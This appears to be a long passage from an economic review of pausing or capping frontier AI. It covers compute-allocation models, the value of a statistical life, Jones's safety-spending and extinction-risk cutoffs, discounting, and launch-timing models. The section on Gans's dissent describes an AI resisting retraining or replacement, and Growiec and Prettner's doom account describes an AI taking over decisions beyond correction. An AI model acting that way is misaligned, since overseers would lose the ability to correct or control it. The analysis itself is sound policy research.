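| Rule | Fitted productivity | Half the productivity | Range across all ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
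| Pause, all compute serves customers | 12.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 to 16.7 |
| Pause, research compute moves to safety | 54.8 | 35.0 | 20.8 to 67.8 |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 58.6 | 34.7 | 15.3 to 70.9 |
| Older models for AI research | 6.8 | −6.4 | −12.1 to 36.0 |
| Risk limit | 10.5 | −20.8 | −24.5 to 73.7 |

Risk limits, which the AI Futures Project prefers, do badly in several versions, partly because Gan assumes that the laboratory slows down only when it reaches the limit, late in the takeoff. A laboratory that learned first could meet the same limit with a remaining risk of 2 percent at the fitted productivity. The benefit of a risk limit therefore depends heavily on whether companies prepare for it early.

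The results also depend on whether safety research needs strong models. The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when going too fast is most dangerous and smarter AIs can help with safety work. In the version where safety research becomes more productive as available compute grows, risk limits lower the risk more than any other rule, by 73.7 points. But in Gan's model, the best time for a single 12-month pause is the start, even when the productivity of safety research triples during the takeoff. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless for the strongest models, the best time moves to month 9, but pausing then lowers the risk by only 3 points more than pausing at once.

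Chips that accumulate during a pause can reduce its benefit by speeding up progress afterward. In Gan's scenario, compute keeps growing, so a 12-month pause at the start postpones the end of the takeoff by only 5.2 months. If safety research continued at its usual rate and gained only those 5.2 months, the risk would fall from 75 percent to about 59 percent, rather than to 40 percent. This catch-up also lowers the pause's economic cost, so an appraiser should assume the same amount of catch-up when estimating costs and benefits.

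Catching up rapidly could also be dangerous. Gan assumes that an advance carries the same step hazard whether it takes three months or one, but the hazard could rise if developers have less time to test each model. The AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. A long agreement would allow more of this compute to build up than a short national pause would.

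Algorithms would improve during a limit too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in the openly published model families Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments, then checked whether researchers could have run them under various caps. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips.

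The experiments behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would begin to apply at 10²⁵ operations, which is 250,000 times as many. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban research into better algorithms, and Barnett's findings show why limiting training runs alone might not be enough for them. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

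If such research kept cutting the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, then after two years a training run at a fixed cap would achieve as much as one nine times larger does today.

A cap might slow algorithmic progress more than Barnett's count suggests, because published papers leave out many failed experiments and later researchers often need far more compute to confirm that a method works at full scale. If past trends continue, a typical new innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100 chips, though researchers might manage with less if they had to. The study also doesn't cover the leading laboratories' secret methods or improvements made after pretraining. Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, since a few may matter much more than the rest.

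Dangerous development could also move to countries or companies outside the limit. In Gan's two-country model, a risk limit that binds only the leader lowers the leader's risk but raises global risk, because the follower keeps racing. A global limit avoids this problem only if governments can detect secret training. The closer the permitted models are to a dangerous level, the less additional work a cheater has to hide.

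Economists have also questioned whether slowing technological progress in general makes the world safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that earlier models treated a world without progress as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can lower the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. In an earlier version, they concluded that speeding up typically increases the risk only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself is dangerous.

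That conclusion is about speeding up all technologies together, whereas a limit on frontier AI slows only one while vaccines, security software and safety research can continue to improve. The argument is therefore a weak objection to a short pause that keeps safety research going, but a stronger one to a long ban, which would also delay any protection advanced AI could provide against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

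## Valuing lives and future benefits

To weigh the costs of a limit against a lower risk of catastrophe, an appraiser needs to put a monetary value on a lower risk of death and compare losses in the next few years with cures and catastrophes that may be decades away.

### What people pay for safety

Suppose 10,000 roofers each accept $1,000 less a year to work for a firm whose better safety gear lowers each roofer's yearly risk of a fatal fall by 1 in 10,000. Each year, they give up $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them dies. Economists would then put the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $10 million. The figure describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price of any particular person's life.

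According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, US agencies estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. Researchers can also look at what people pay for smoke alarms and bike helmets, or ask them how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death, which is more common in Europe. None of these methods is fully reliable. Wages are a poor guide if workers misjudge the danger, and survey respondents don't have to pay the sum they name.

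American economists often value a statistical life at a round $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* now gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the deaths prevented by limits on soot and ozone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026). It still estimates what these limits cost industry. An appraisal of an AI limit that counted industry's costs but put no value on prevented deaths would leave out the limit's main benefit.

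### How much to spend on AI safety

Jones (2025) makes the most direct use of the VSL for AI risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US GDP per head (about $85,000). Because people would be paying to protect the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years, they could spread the cost over two decades, at roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

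This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much they should actually spend also depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of GDP that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Risk is the remaining chance of extinction. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, multiplying the three gives 0.018, so spending about 1.8 percent of GDP would be worthwhile.

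Jones then estimates how effective safety spending is from explicit assumptions. In his baseline, AI carries a one-time, 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Safety spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the total to 0.75 percent. The best policy in this scenario is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows how the results change when he varies one assumption at a time.

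| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
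| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Only the last row puts any weight on people who are not yet born.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including initial risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. Optimal spending is zero when even the first dollar removes too little risk to be worth it. In the baseline, this happens when the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent, according to a calculation from Jones's equation.

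The 8.1 percent average depends on the ranges Jones chose. Nobody has measured how well safety spending works, so he assumes that spending a year's GDP could remove between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. His more modest conclusion, that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, is better supported. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said this would be more than $310 billion a year.

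### The comparison with Covid

Jones supports his large numbers by comparing AI with Covid-19. In 2020, the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed home to avoid the disease, which killed about 0.3 percent of the population. He argues that if AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

The 0.3 percent counts people who died despite the precautions. The benefit of giving up output was the deaths prevented, and nobody knows exactly how many. Jones also concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. He told Gilson that the point holds either way, because it is easy to justify large sums to avoid outcomes that kill people.

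The economist Judith Chevalier raises another difference in her published comment on the paper (Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*). People who stayed home during the pandemic mainly lowered their own risk, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Nobody can buy private protection from extinction. The pandemic therefore shows that a rich country will accept losing several percent of GDP for a year to avoid many deaths, but it doesn't show how much that country would pay to reduce AI risk.

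### From spending to delay

Jones models spending money on AI safety. He assumes that AI will be developed and that incomes will grow at the same rate however much people spend on safety. The only cost is the consumption they give up to pay for it. In a 2025 talk on the paper, he listed slowing down as one possible way to reduce the risk, but he did not model it.

Spending to reduce AI risk may be hard to separate from delaying AI development. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI develops. For example, a laboratory that moves half its compute to safety research has less left for building the next model.

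To apply Jones's result to a delay, an appraiser has to assume that losing a dollar of income to the delay is as bad as paying a dollar for safety. The appraiser also needs a separate estimate of how much risk the delay removes, because Jones's effectiveness figures measure how well spending reduces risk. The delay may also cause deaths by postponing medical progress, which spending in his model never does, and the appraiser has to subtract those deaths from the benefit.

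In the earlier example, a one-year pause costs a total of 16 percent of one year's output, or $13,600 for an average American, because developers later catch up. At a VSL of $10 million, the pause is worth it if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.14 percentage points. If delays in medicine also cause 3.1 million deaths worldwide, everyone's risk of death rises by about 0.04 points, and the pause has to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.17 points.

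If developers instead never catch up and output stays 8 percent lower, an American would lose $272,000 over 40 years, at today's incomes and without discounting. To offset that loss, the pause would have to lower the risk by 2.7 percentage points, before counting any deaths caused by delays in medical progress.

### Does the VSL fit extinction?

Studies of wages and purchases measure what people pay to avoid risks of around 1 in 10,000. Some of the possible reductions in AI risk are more than a thousand times larger. At the usual value of a statistical life, a cut of 10 percentage points would be worth $1 million per person, which is more than most people have. Their wealth limits what they could pay to reduce a risk, but not what they would demand to accept a large one, since no amount of money is of use to someone who is certain to die.

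Jones's model partly deals with this. As people spend more on safety, they have less left for everything else, so each further dollar is harder to give up. A shortcut version of his formula ignores this effect and understates how quickly additional safety spending becomes less effective, so it puts safety spending at 40 percent of GDP instead of 15.8 percent. Multiplying the VSL by the reduction in risk is therefore reasonable for a reduction of a few tenths of a percentage point, but not for the 36 points that a year's delay might remove if the starting risk were 75 percent.

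The VSL also depends on income. Chevalier notes that European estimates are about half as large as American ones. Lashkari cites studies in which a 1 percent rise in income raises the VSL by 0.5 to 1 percent. Scaling the American figure to world income per head, which is roughly $14,000, gives a world VSL of about $1.6 million if the VSL rises 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in income, and about $4 million if it rises 0.5 percent.

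Using a separate VSL for each country would make an American life count many times as much as a Malawian one, while using the American figure everywhere would imply that Malawians should give up many years' income for a small cut in their risk of death. If the VSL rises in proportion to income, an appraiser can avoid both problems by stating costs and benefits as shares of each person's income. Cutting the risk of death by 1 percentage point is then worth a little over a year's income in every country.

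A harder problem is that the VSL doesn't distinguish a certain loss of 10 percent of humanity from a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because the expected number of deaths and each person's own risk are the same. But billions of survivors could rebuild after the first disaster, while extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

Public opinion on how bad extinction would be depends on how researchers ask. In a survey cited by Shulman and Thornley, 23 percent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

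Chevalier looks at what governments pay to prevent extinction. She estimates the United States has spent about $3 billion on defense against asteroids. She guesses this halved the risk, which saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation over ten years. The implied value of a life is about $750,000, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

Chevalier's figure is probably too low as a ten-year estimate, because she counts an asteroid that could destroy one American city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. But the protection should last longer than ten years, which lowers the value. Low spending is also weak evidence of what people want. Chevalier suggests that voters may find such small probabilities hard to grasp, and that countries may be relying on each other to pay.

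Disagreement about the probabilities can also matter. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means disliking a gamble more when its odds are unknown. A very cautious person might judge each option by the worst odds that seem plausible. In Jones's model, that could mean using a risk of 2 percent instead of 1 percent, which would raise spending from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP. But someone this cautious should also assume the worst about the losses from a delay.

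### Gans's dissent

Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper, doubts that a superintelligent AI would see people as a threat to its existence and kill them. In his view, AI is so valuable to people that they are not slowing it down, so a superintelligence would have little reason to feel threatened or kill anyone as long as it stayed valuable. He is more worried about people using weaker AI to do harm.

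The argument seems to have no published reply, but it has a weakness. Companies value their AI models and still retrain and replace them all the time. An AI with its own goals could have reason to resist being retrained or replaced, even if nobody wanted to stop using AI altogether. Shulman and Thornley write that a powerful AI might learn that letting people modify it or turn it off is a poor way to achieve its goal. An AI might also harm people because it wanted the resources they use, even if it didn't see them as a threat.

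Gans's argument could still change the result substantially. If someone persuaded by it lowered their estimate of the risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, the best level of spending in Jones's baseline would fall from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero.

### Discounting

Discounting converts a future benefit into its value today. At a yearly rate *r*, a benefit that arrives in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of its full amount. A $100 benefit 30 years away is worth $55 today at 2 percent and $13 at 7 percent.

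One reason to discount future benefits is pure time preference, which means caring less about something only because it comes later. Many people are impatient in this way about their own lives, but many philosophers reject pure time preference for decisions that affect others, because a death in 2056 is as bad for the person who dies as a death in 2026.

Another reason is that people will probably be richer in the future, so an extra dollar will do them less good. The Ramsey rule, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, combines the two:

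*r* = *ρ* + *γg*.

Here *ρ* is pure time preference, *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *γ* is utility curvature (how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer). If *ρ* is 1 percent and *γ* is 2, consumption growth of 2 percent a year gives a discount rate of 5 percent. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, the discount rate would be 21 percent. Very fast growth therefore makes each dollar of later income less valuable, which reduces the cost of postponing it.

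Governments often use market interest rates instead, on the grounds that money spent on a policy could have earned a return elsewhere. The long-standing US guidance uses 7 percent for money that would have been invested and 3 percent for money that would have been consumed. The Biden administration replaced both with 2 percent in 2023, and the Trump administration has since restored the old rates, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) argues that most of the government's own reviewers thought the 2023 approach to discounting was ill-advised.

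The 2023 guidance also used lower discount rates for the distant future, falling to 1.1 percent after about 140 years, because the right rate is uncertain. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. Then $100 received in 100 years is worth $37 today at the first rate and 12 cents at the second. The average is about $18.50, which is equivalent to discounting at a constant 1.7 percent, not at the 4 percent average of the two rates.

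An appraiser has to discount deaths from delayed cures and deaths from a future catastrophe at the same rate. If both would occur in 30 years, discounting reduces them by the same proportion and can't change which is larger. If they would occur at different times, a high rate favors preventing whichever comes first. For example, a delay might prevent an expected 1 million deaths from a catastrophe in 10 years but cause 2 million deaths in 30 years because cures arrive late. After discounting, the deaths prevented would outweigh the deaths caused only if the annual rate were above about 3.5%.

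| Discount rate | Deaths prevented in 10 years, today's weight | Deaths caused in 30 years, today's weight | Which is larger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Deaths caused |
| 2% | 820,000 | 1,104,000 | Deaths caused |
| 7% | 508,000 | 263,000 | Deaths prevented |

Treating lives like money probably discounts them too much, because the VSL rises as people get richer. If it rises in proportion to income and *γ* is 1, the rise cancels the growth part of the Ramsey rule, leaving only pure time preference. An appraiser who discounts lives at 7 percent should therefore at least let the VSL grow over time.

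The discount rate also should not include the chance of an AI catastrophe if the appraisal already counts that chance separately. Otherwise the same risk would reduce the value of the future twice.

### When future generations count

Suppose advanced AI would benefit people by the same amount every year for 10,000 years. Without discounting, a one-year delay loses one ten-thousandth of the total, while extinction loses all of it. The delay would then be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the delay loses about a fiftieth of the total, so it would have to lower the risk by about 2 points. Counting benefits to future generations therefore makes a large difference only if the discount rate is very low. In Bostrom's model of the timing of superintelligence, discounting also affects how long a delay is worth accepting.

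Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can justify much more spending against catastrophes without counting future generations. They consider a ten-year program against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States up to $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At a low value of $7 million per statistical life, these are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent, which still exceeds the program's cost.

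About 80 percent of the years of life the program would save belong to Americans who are already alive. Counting only those years leaves a benefit of $517 billion. But if the whole benefit came after 30 years instead of ten, it would be worth $167 billion at a 7 percent discount rate, and the program would fail the test, while at 2 percent it would be worth $701 billion and the program would pass.

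The 0.1-point figure is a judgment, and only a small part of the money would go to AI safety, so the result can't be applied directly to a limit on AI. But the same method shows why countries might accept a limit together that none would accept alone. A $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States on these assumptions, but could be worthwhile if other countries shared the cost.

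Shulman and Thornley reject the stronger view that governments should treat the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important. A government that acted on it would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or pay researchers to stop working on technologies that pose only very small dangers, and voters would not support this for long.

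They propose instead that governments value benefits to future generations at what citizens are willing to pay for them. If every American would give $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, for example on refuges whose occupants could rebuild civilization after a disaster. An appraiser of a limit on AI could similarly ask how much income people would give up for the sake of later generations, and add that sum to the value people place on their own safety.

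## Deciding how much extinction risk faster growth could justify

People who expect AI to bring great wealth and better medicine might accept some risk of extinction to get them. A risk cutoff is the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead with AI is still worthwhile in a given model. The best-known cutoffs come from two models in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the journal version of his 2023 working paper.

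### How long to keep using a risky technology

In the first model, people use AI for *T* years and then stop. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. Survivors then keep the consumption they have reached, *c*, forever. The best *T* is the one that maximizes

exp(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*).

The first factor is the chance of survival. The second, *u*(*c*), is the utility of living for a year at consumption *c*, on a scale where death has a utility of zero.

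Using AI for slightly longer lowers the chance of survival at the rate *δ*, which costs *δ* × *u*(*c*). It also raises consumption by *g* × *c*, and each extra unit adds the marginal utility *u*′(*c*). People should stop when the cost equals the gain, which happens when

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*.

Here *v*(*c*) is again the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones spreads a $10 million value of a statistical life over 40 remaining years, which gives $250,000 per year of life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6.

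As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. If *c* is consumption relative to today's level, *v* equals 6 + ln *c* when γ is 1 and 7*c* − 1, which rises faster, when γ is 2.

Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and tries two made-up values for the yearly risk. At a 1 percent risk, *g*/*δ* is 10, so people should use AI until *v* rises from 6 to 10.

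| γ | Rise in consumption | Years of use | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, *g*/*δ* is only 5, which is below the starting *v* of 6, so people should stop at once, whatever the value of γ. With logarithmic utility, doubling the risk cuts the recommended period of use from 40 years to zero. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk to within a factor of two, so the model can't be used to decide whether to stop.

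### A single gamble

In the second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI. If it does, either everyone dies immediately, with probability *δ*, or consumption grows faster and people may live longer. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date. The effective discount rate is 2 percent, made up of the 1 percent death rate and another 1 percent for time preference minus the birth rate. If *U* is the discounted total, the risk cutoff is

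*δ*\* = 1 − *U*(without AI)/*U*(with AI).

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The case where γ is 2 shows why infinite consumption makes so little difference. Utility is then 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The discounted total is 325 without AI, 342 with 10 percent growth and 350 with infinite consumption. A 4.9 percent chance of extinction would reduce the expected total with 10 percent growth from 342 to 325, the same as without AI.

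This ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives, because each added year is worth between 6 and 7. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate to 1.5 percent and raises the total under 10 percent growth to 458. By the same formula, halving the death rate without any extra growth would justify a risk of 26 percent, so nearly all of the 29 percent comes from medicine.

The cutoff depends on a forecast of how much AI would reduce deaths and how soon. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. If AI prevented 5 percent of deaths instead of half, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10 percent growth would be 7.3 percent. If it halved deaths but took 20 years to do so, the cutoff would be about 23 percent.

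An appraiser should compare the cutoff with the risk from AI powerful enough to bring these gains. Jones considers this kind of AI the most likely to be dangerous.

### When the future counts for more

In Jones's model, caring more about the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, lowering the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points reduces the maximum acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the maximum rises from 30 to 91 percent.

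This happens because the death rate is part of the effective discount rate, which is now 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A constant yearly benefit is worth its size divided by the discount rate, so the future is worth about 182 years of benefit without AI and 2,000 years with it. A gamble that could make the future 11 times as valuable is worth taking even if it fails nine times out of ten.

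The 91 percent depends on a discount rate very close to zero. If time preference and the birth rate canceled out exactly, the effective rates would be 1 and 0.5 percent, and the cutoff would be 52 percent. Jones gets a similar result from a simpler example with no discounting and constant births. Doubling life expectancy then doubles the number of people alive at any time, which justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

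### Much stricter cutoffs

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for catastrophes that come long after people adopt AI. In their account, doom requires that AI becomes better than people at all valuable work and takes over the main decisions. Then either its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or they go wrong later and nobody can correct them. If each of these four steps has a probability of 50 percent, the chance of doom is 19 percent.

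They assume that growth takes off only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold production back. If people could stay in charge and still get most of the growth, they would not need to accept the risk of a takeover.

The table shows how much extinction risk a planner acting for all of humanity would accept if AI raised growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year and the discount rate were 3 percent. The first entry in the last row is a calculation from their formula.

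| Danger | Acceptable if γ = 1 | Acceptable if γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate extinction | Up to 45% | Up to 0.28% |
| Certain extinction at a later date | After 42 years or more | After 196 years or more |
| Extinction after 50 years, plus a 0.003% immediate risk | Any probability | Up to 1.2% |
| Yearly hazard that rises with consumption | If it starts below about 0.9% | Practically never |

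Growiec and Prettner prefer the last column, but its figures depend on an implausibly high value of life. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth nothing. With γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an average American. Jones assumes six years of consumption, or $250,000. With his value, the cutoff for the risk of immediate extinction would be about 16 percent instead of 0.28 percent.

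They also find that, with logarithmic utility, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. At 30 percent growth, consumption would return to today's level in about seven years, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. The figure is the most people would give up to remove the entire risk, which no known safety program can be sure of doing.

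### How quickly extra consumption loses value

The choice of γ changes the cutoffs more than almost anything else. Most estimates from studies of how people save and take risks are above 1, and 1.5 is common. Jones doesn't report results for 1.5, but his formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent if growth is 10 percent, or 34 percent if AI also halves deaths.

These studies cover much smaller decisions than whether to risk extinction. Growiec and Prettner concede that γ also describes people's willingness to shift consumption between years, and that this willingness may reveal little about how much existential risk they would accept.

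Supporters of a lower γ could add that the estimates come from choices among existing goods, while AI might create new ones that people value highly. This objection is reasonable, although Jones already counts longer life, perhaps the most valuable of these goods, separately. Jones also finds it unappealing that, with a γ of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption.

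Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest they are much less cautious than most people. A cutoff based on the average person's preferences can show how much risk these leaders ought to accept on everyone's behalf, but it won't predict how much they will accept.

### Future people and extinction

Jones counts a larger population as better but lets AI change only the death rate. Splitting Infinity's *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* argues that AI able to double lifespans could surely affect births too. In the blog's version of the model, which assumes infinite consumption, the acceptable extinction risk would rise from 30 to 52 percent if AI raised population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. With even faster population growth, near-certain extinction would be an acceptable risk under the model.

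To avoid this, Splitting Infinity lets each additional person count for less as the population grows. The acceptable risk falls to 36 percent if value rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8 percent if it levels off faster. In the second case, additional people make almost no difference, so the acceptable risk is close to the 7.1 percent that Jones finds for infinite consumption alone.

Someone who sees no value in creating more people can still accept Jones's cutoff of 29 percent. If the birth rate is zero and time preference is 1 percent, the formula covers only people alive today and gives the same cutoff. The 91 percent cutoff doesn't hold with a zero birth rate, because it would require people to care more about their later years than about the present.

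Like the VSL, Jones's model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, a view that would justify lower cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for this view: a population can replace individuals who die, but it can't recover if everyone dies at once.

They suggest that a higher discount rate could represent this extra aversion to extinction. But in their results for γ = 1.5, raising the rate from 1 to 3 percent increases the acceptable immediate risk from 0.22 to 0.28 percent. Giving extinction more weight directly is simpler. If extinction is twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, every cutoff in Jones's second model halves, so the 29 percent cutoff becomes 14.5 percent.

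### Growth that lowers the risk

None of these cutoffs accounts for the possibility, raised by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, that faster growth lowers total risk. In their basic model, the hazard depends on the level of technology, so each level adds risk equal to its hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Moving through a dangerous stage twice as fast halves the risk from that stage, provided that a safer one follows.

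The hazard first rises as dangerous technologies appear, then falls as a richer society spends more on protection. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The same curvature that makes people reluctant to gamble in Jones's model therefore also leads them to buy safety as they get richer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example with a 0.1 percent annual risk of catastrophe today and a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ahead ten years in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same reasoning, halting all technology for a year would lower it by less than 0.1 points. That loss is much smaller than the 2 points a year's pause would take off a 5 percent risk, even at half of Gan's fitted productivity. Halting all technology forever would eventually make catastrophe certain, because the annual risk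 would never fall.

The argument is weaker for step hazard. If the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development, as in Jones's first model, faster development doesn't change the total risk. One objection in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* is that this is like drawing balls from an urn, where drawing faster only means reaching the dangerous ball sooner.

If the yearly hazard instead rises with the square of the speed at which a technology is developed, halving that speed halves the total step hazard. According to the newest version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth adds to step hazard in such cases, but the safest growth rate is still above zero.

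Another objection in the forum discussion draws on Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people than work on safe AI. If so, faster growth would help unsafe AI work more. Speeding up everything except the most dangerous technology avoids this problem. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says such selective development could be quite valuable for several years if transformative AI is near.

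### What the cutoffs mean for a pause

Jones's second model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so it greatly overstates the cost of a temporary pause.

With γ = 2, 10 percent growth, half as many deaths and a 10 percent risk of extinction, adopting AI now has an expected value of 412, compared with 410 for adopting it a year later at the same risk and 325 for never adopting it. Waiting a year therefore loses about a fortieth as much expected value as a permanent ban, and it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent.

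A risk below the cutoff therefore doesn't justify going ahead immediately, nor does a higher risk justify a permanent ban if safety research could reduce it. Jones writes that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered, and to apply calculations like his once it can't. Tom Houlden has extended the model to include such delays.

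## Deciding how long a delay is worth accepting

Waiting another year is worthwhile only as long as the resulting reduction in AI risk is worth more than the delay costs. Each further year usually reduces the risk by less, because less risk remains as AI gets safer. Economists and philosophers who model the timing of AI largely agree on this rule but disagree about what a year of waiting costs.

In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the cost is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before superintelligence can prevent it. If *p* is the probability that launching superintelligence causes extinction and *h* is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the best time to launch is when the yearly fall in *p* equals

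*h* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* is 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and *h* is 0.1 percent, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example. The first year of waiting removes about 0.5 percentage points of AI risk and adds 0.1 points of other risk. Waiting remains worthwhile for about 16 years, until *p* is just under 1 percent. If *h* were 1 percent, launching immediately would be best. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

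Binder also warns that it is rational for selfish people to accept larger risks, because they will probably die of something else if they wait. A safety technique that cuts the risk from 40 to 15 percent could therefore do harm if it leads someone to launch who would otherwise have waited.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom measures the cost of waiting in years of life lost by people alive today. With his averages of 40 remaining years now and 1,400 after a successful launch, a launch that kills everyone with probability *x* raises life expectancy when

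(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

Critics object that nobody should call such a risk acceptable. The formula would also justify killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, since the average would then be 42 years. Bostrom has replied that 97 percent is only the point at which launching stops raising life expectancy. That calculation leaves out inequality and people's dislike of risk, which his later models partly include. He adds that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that letting a technology develop is not.

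The reply is fair, although his own table labels these figures "Acceptable AI-risk". But anyone who gives some weight to future generations should consider the gamble even worse than the certain deaths, because those deaths would leave survivors.

The threshold also depends on the assumed life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33 percent. But it would still be 63 percent if there were just a 5 percent chance of living the assumed 1,400 years and no change in lifespan otherwise, because even a small chance of living that long greatly raises the average.

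### The best delay

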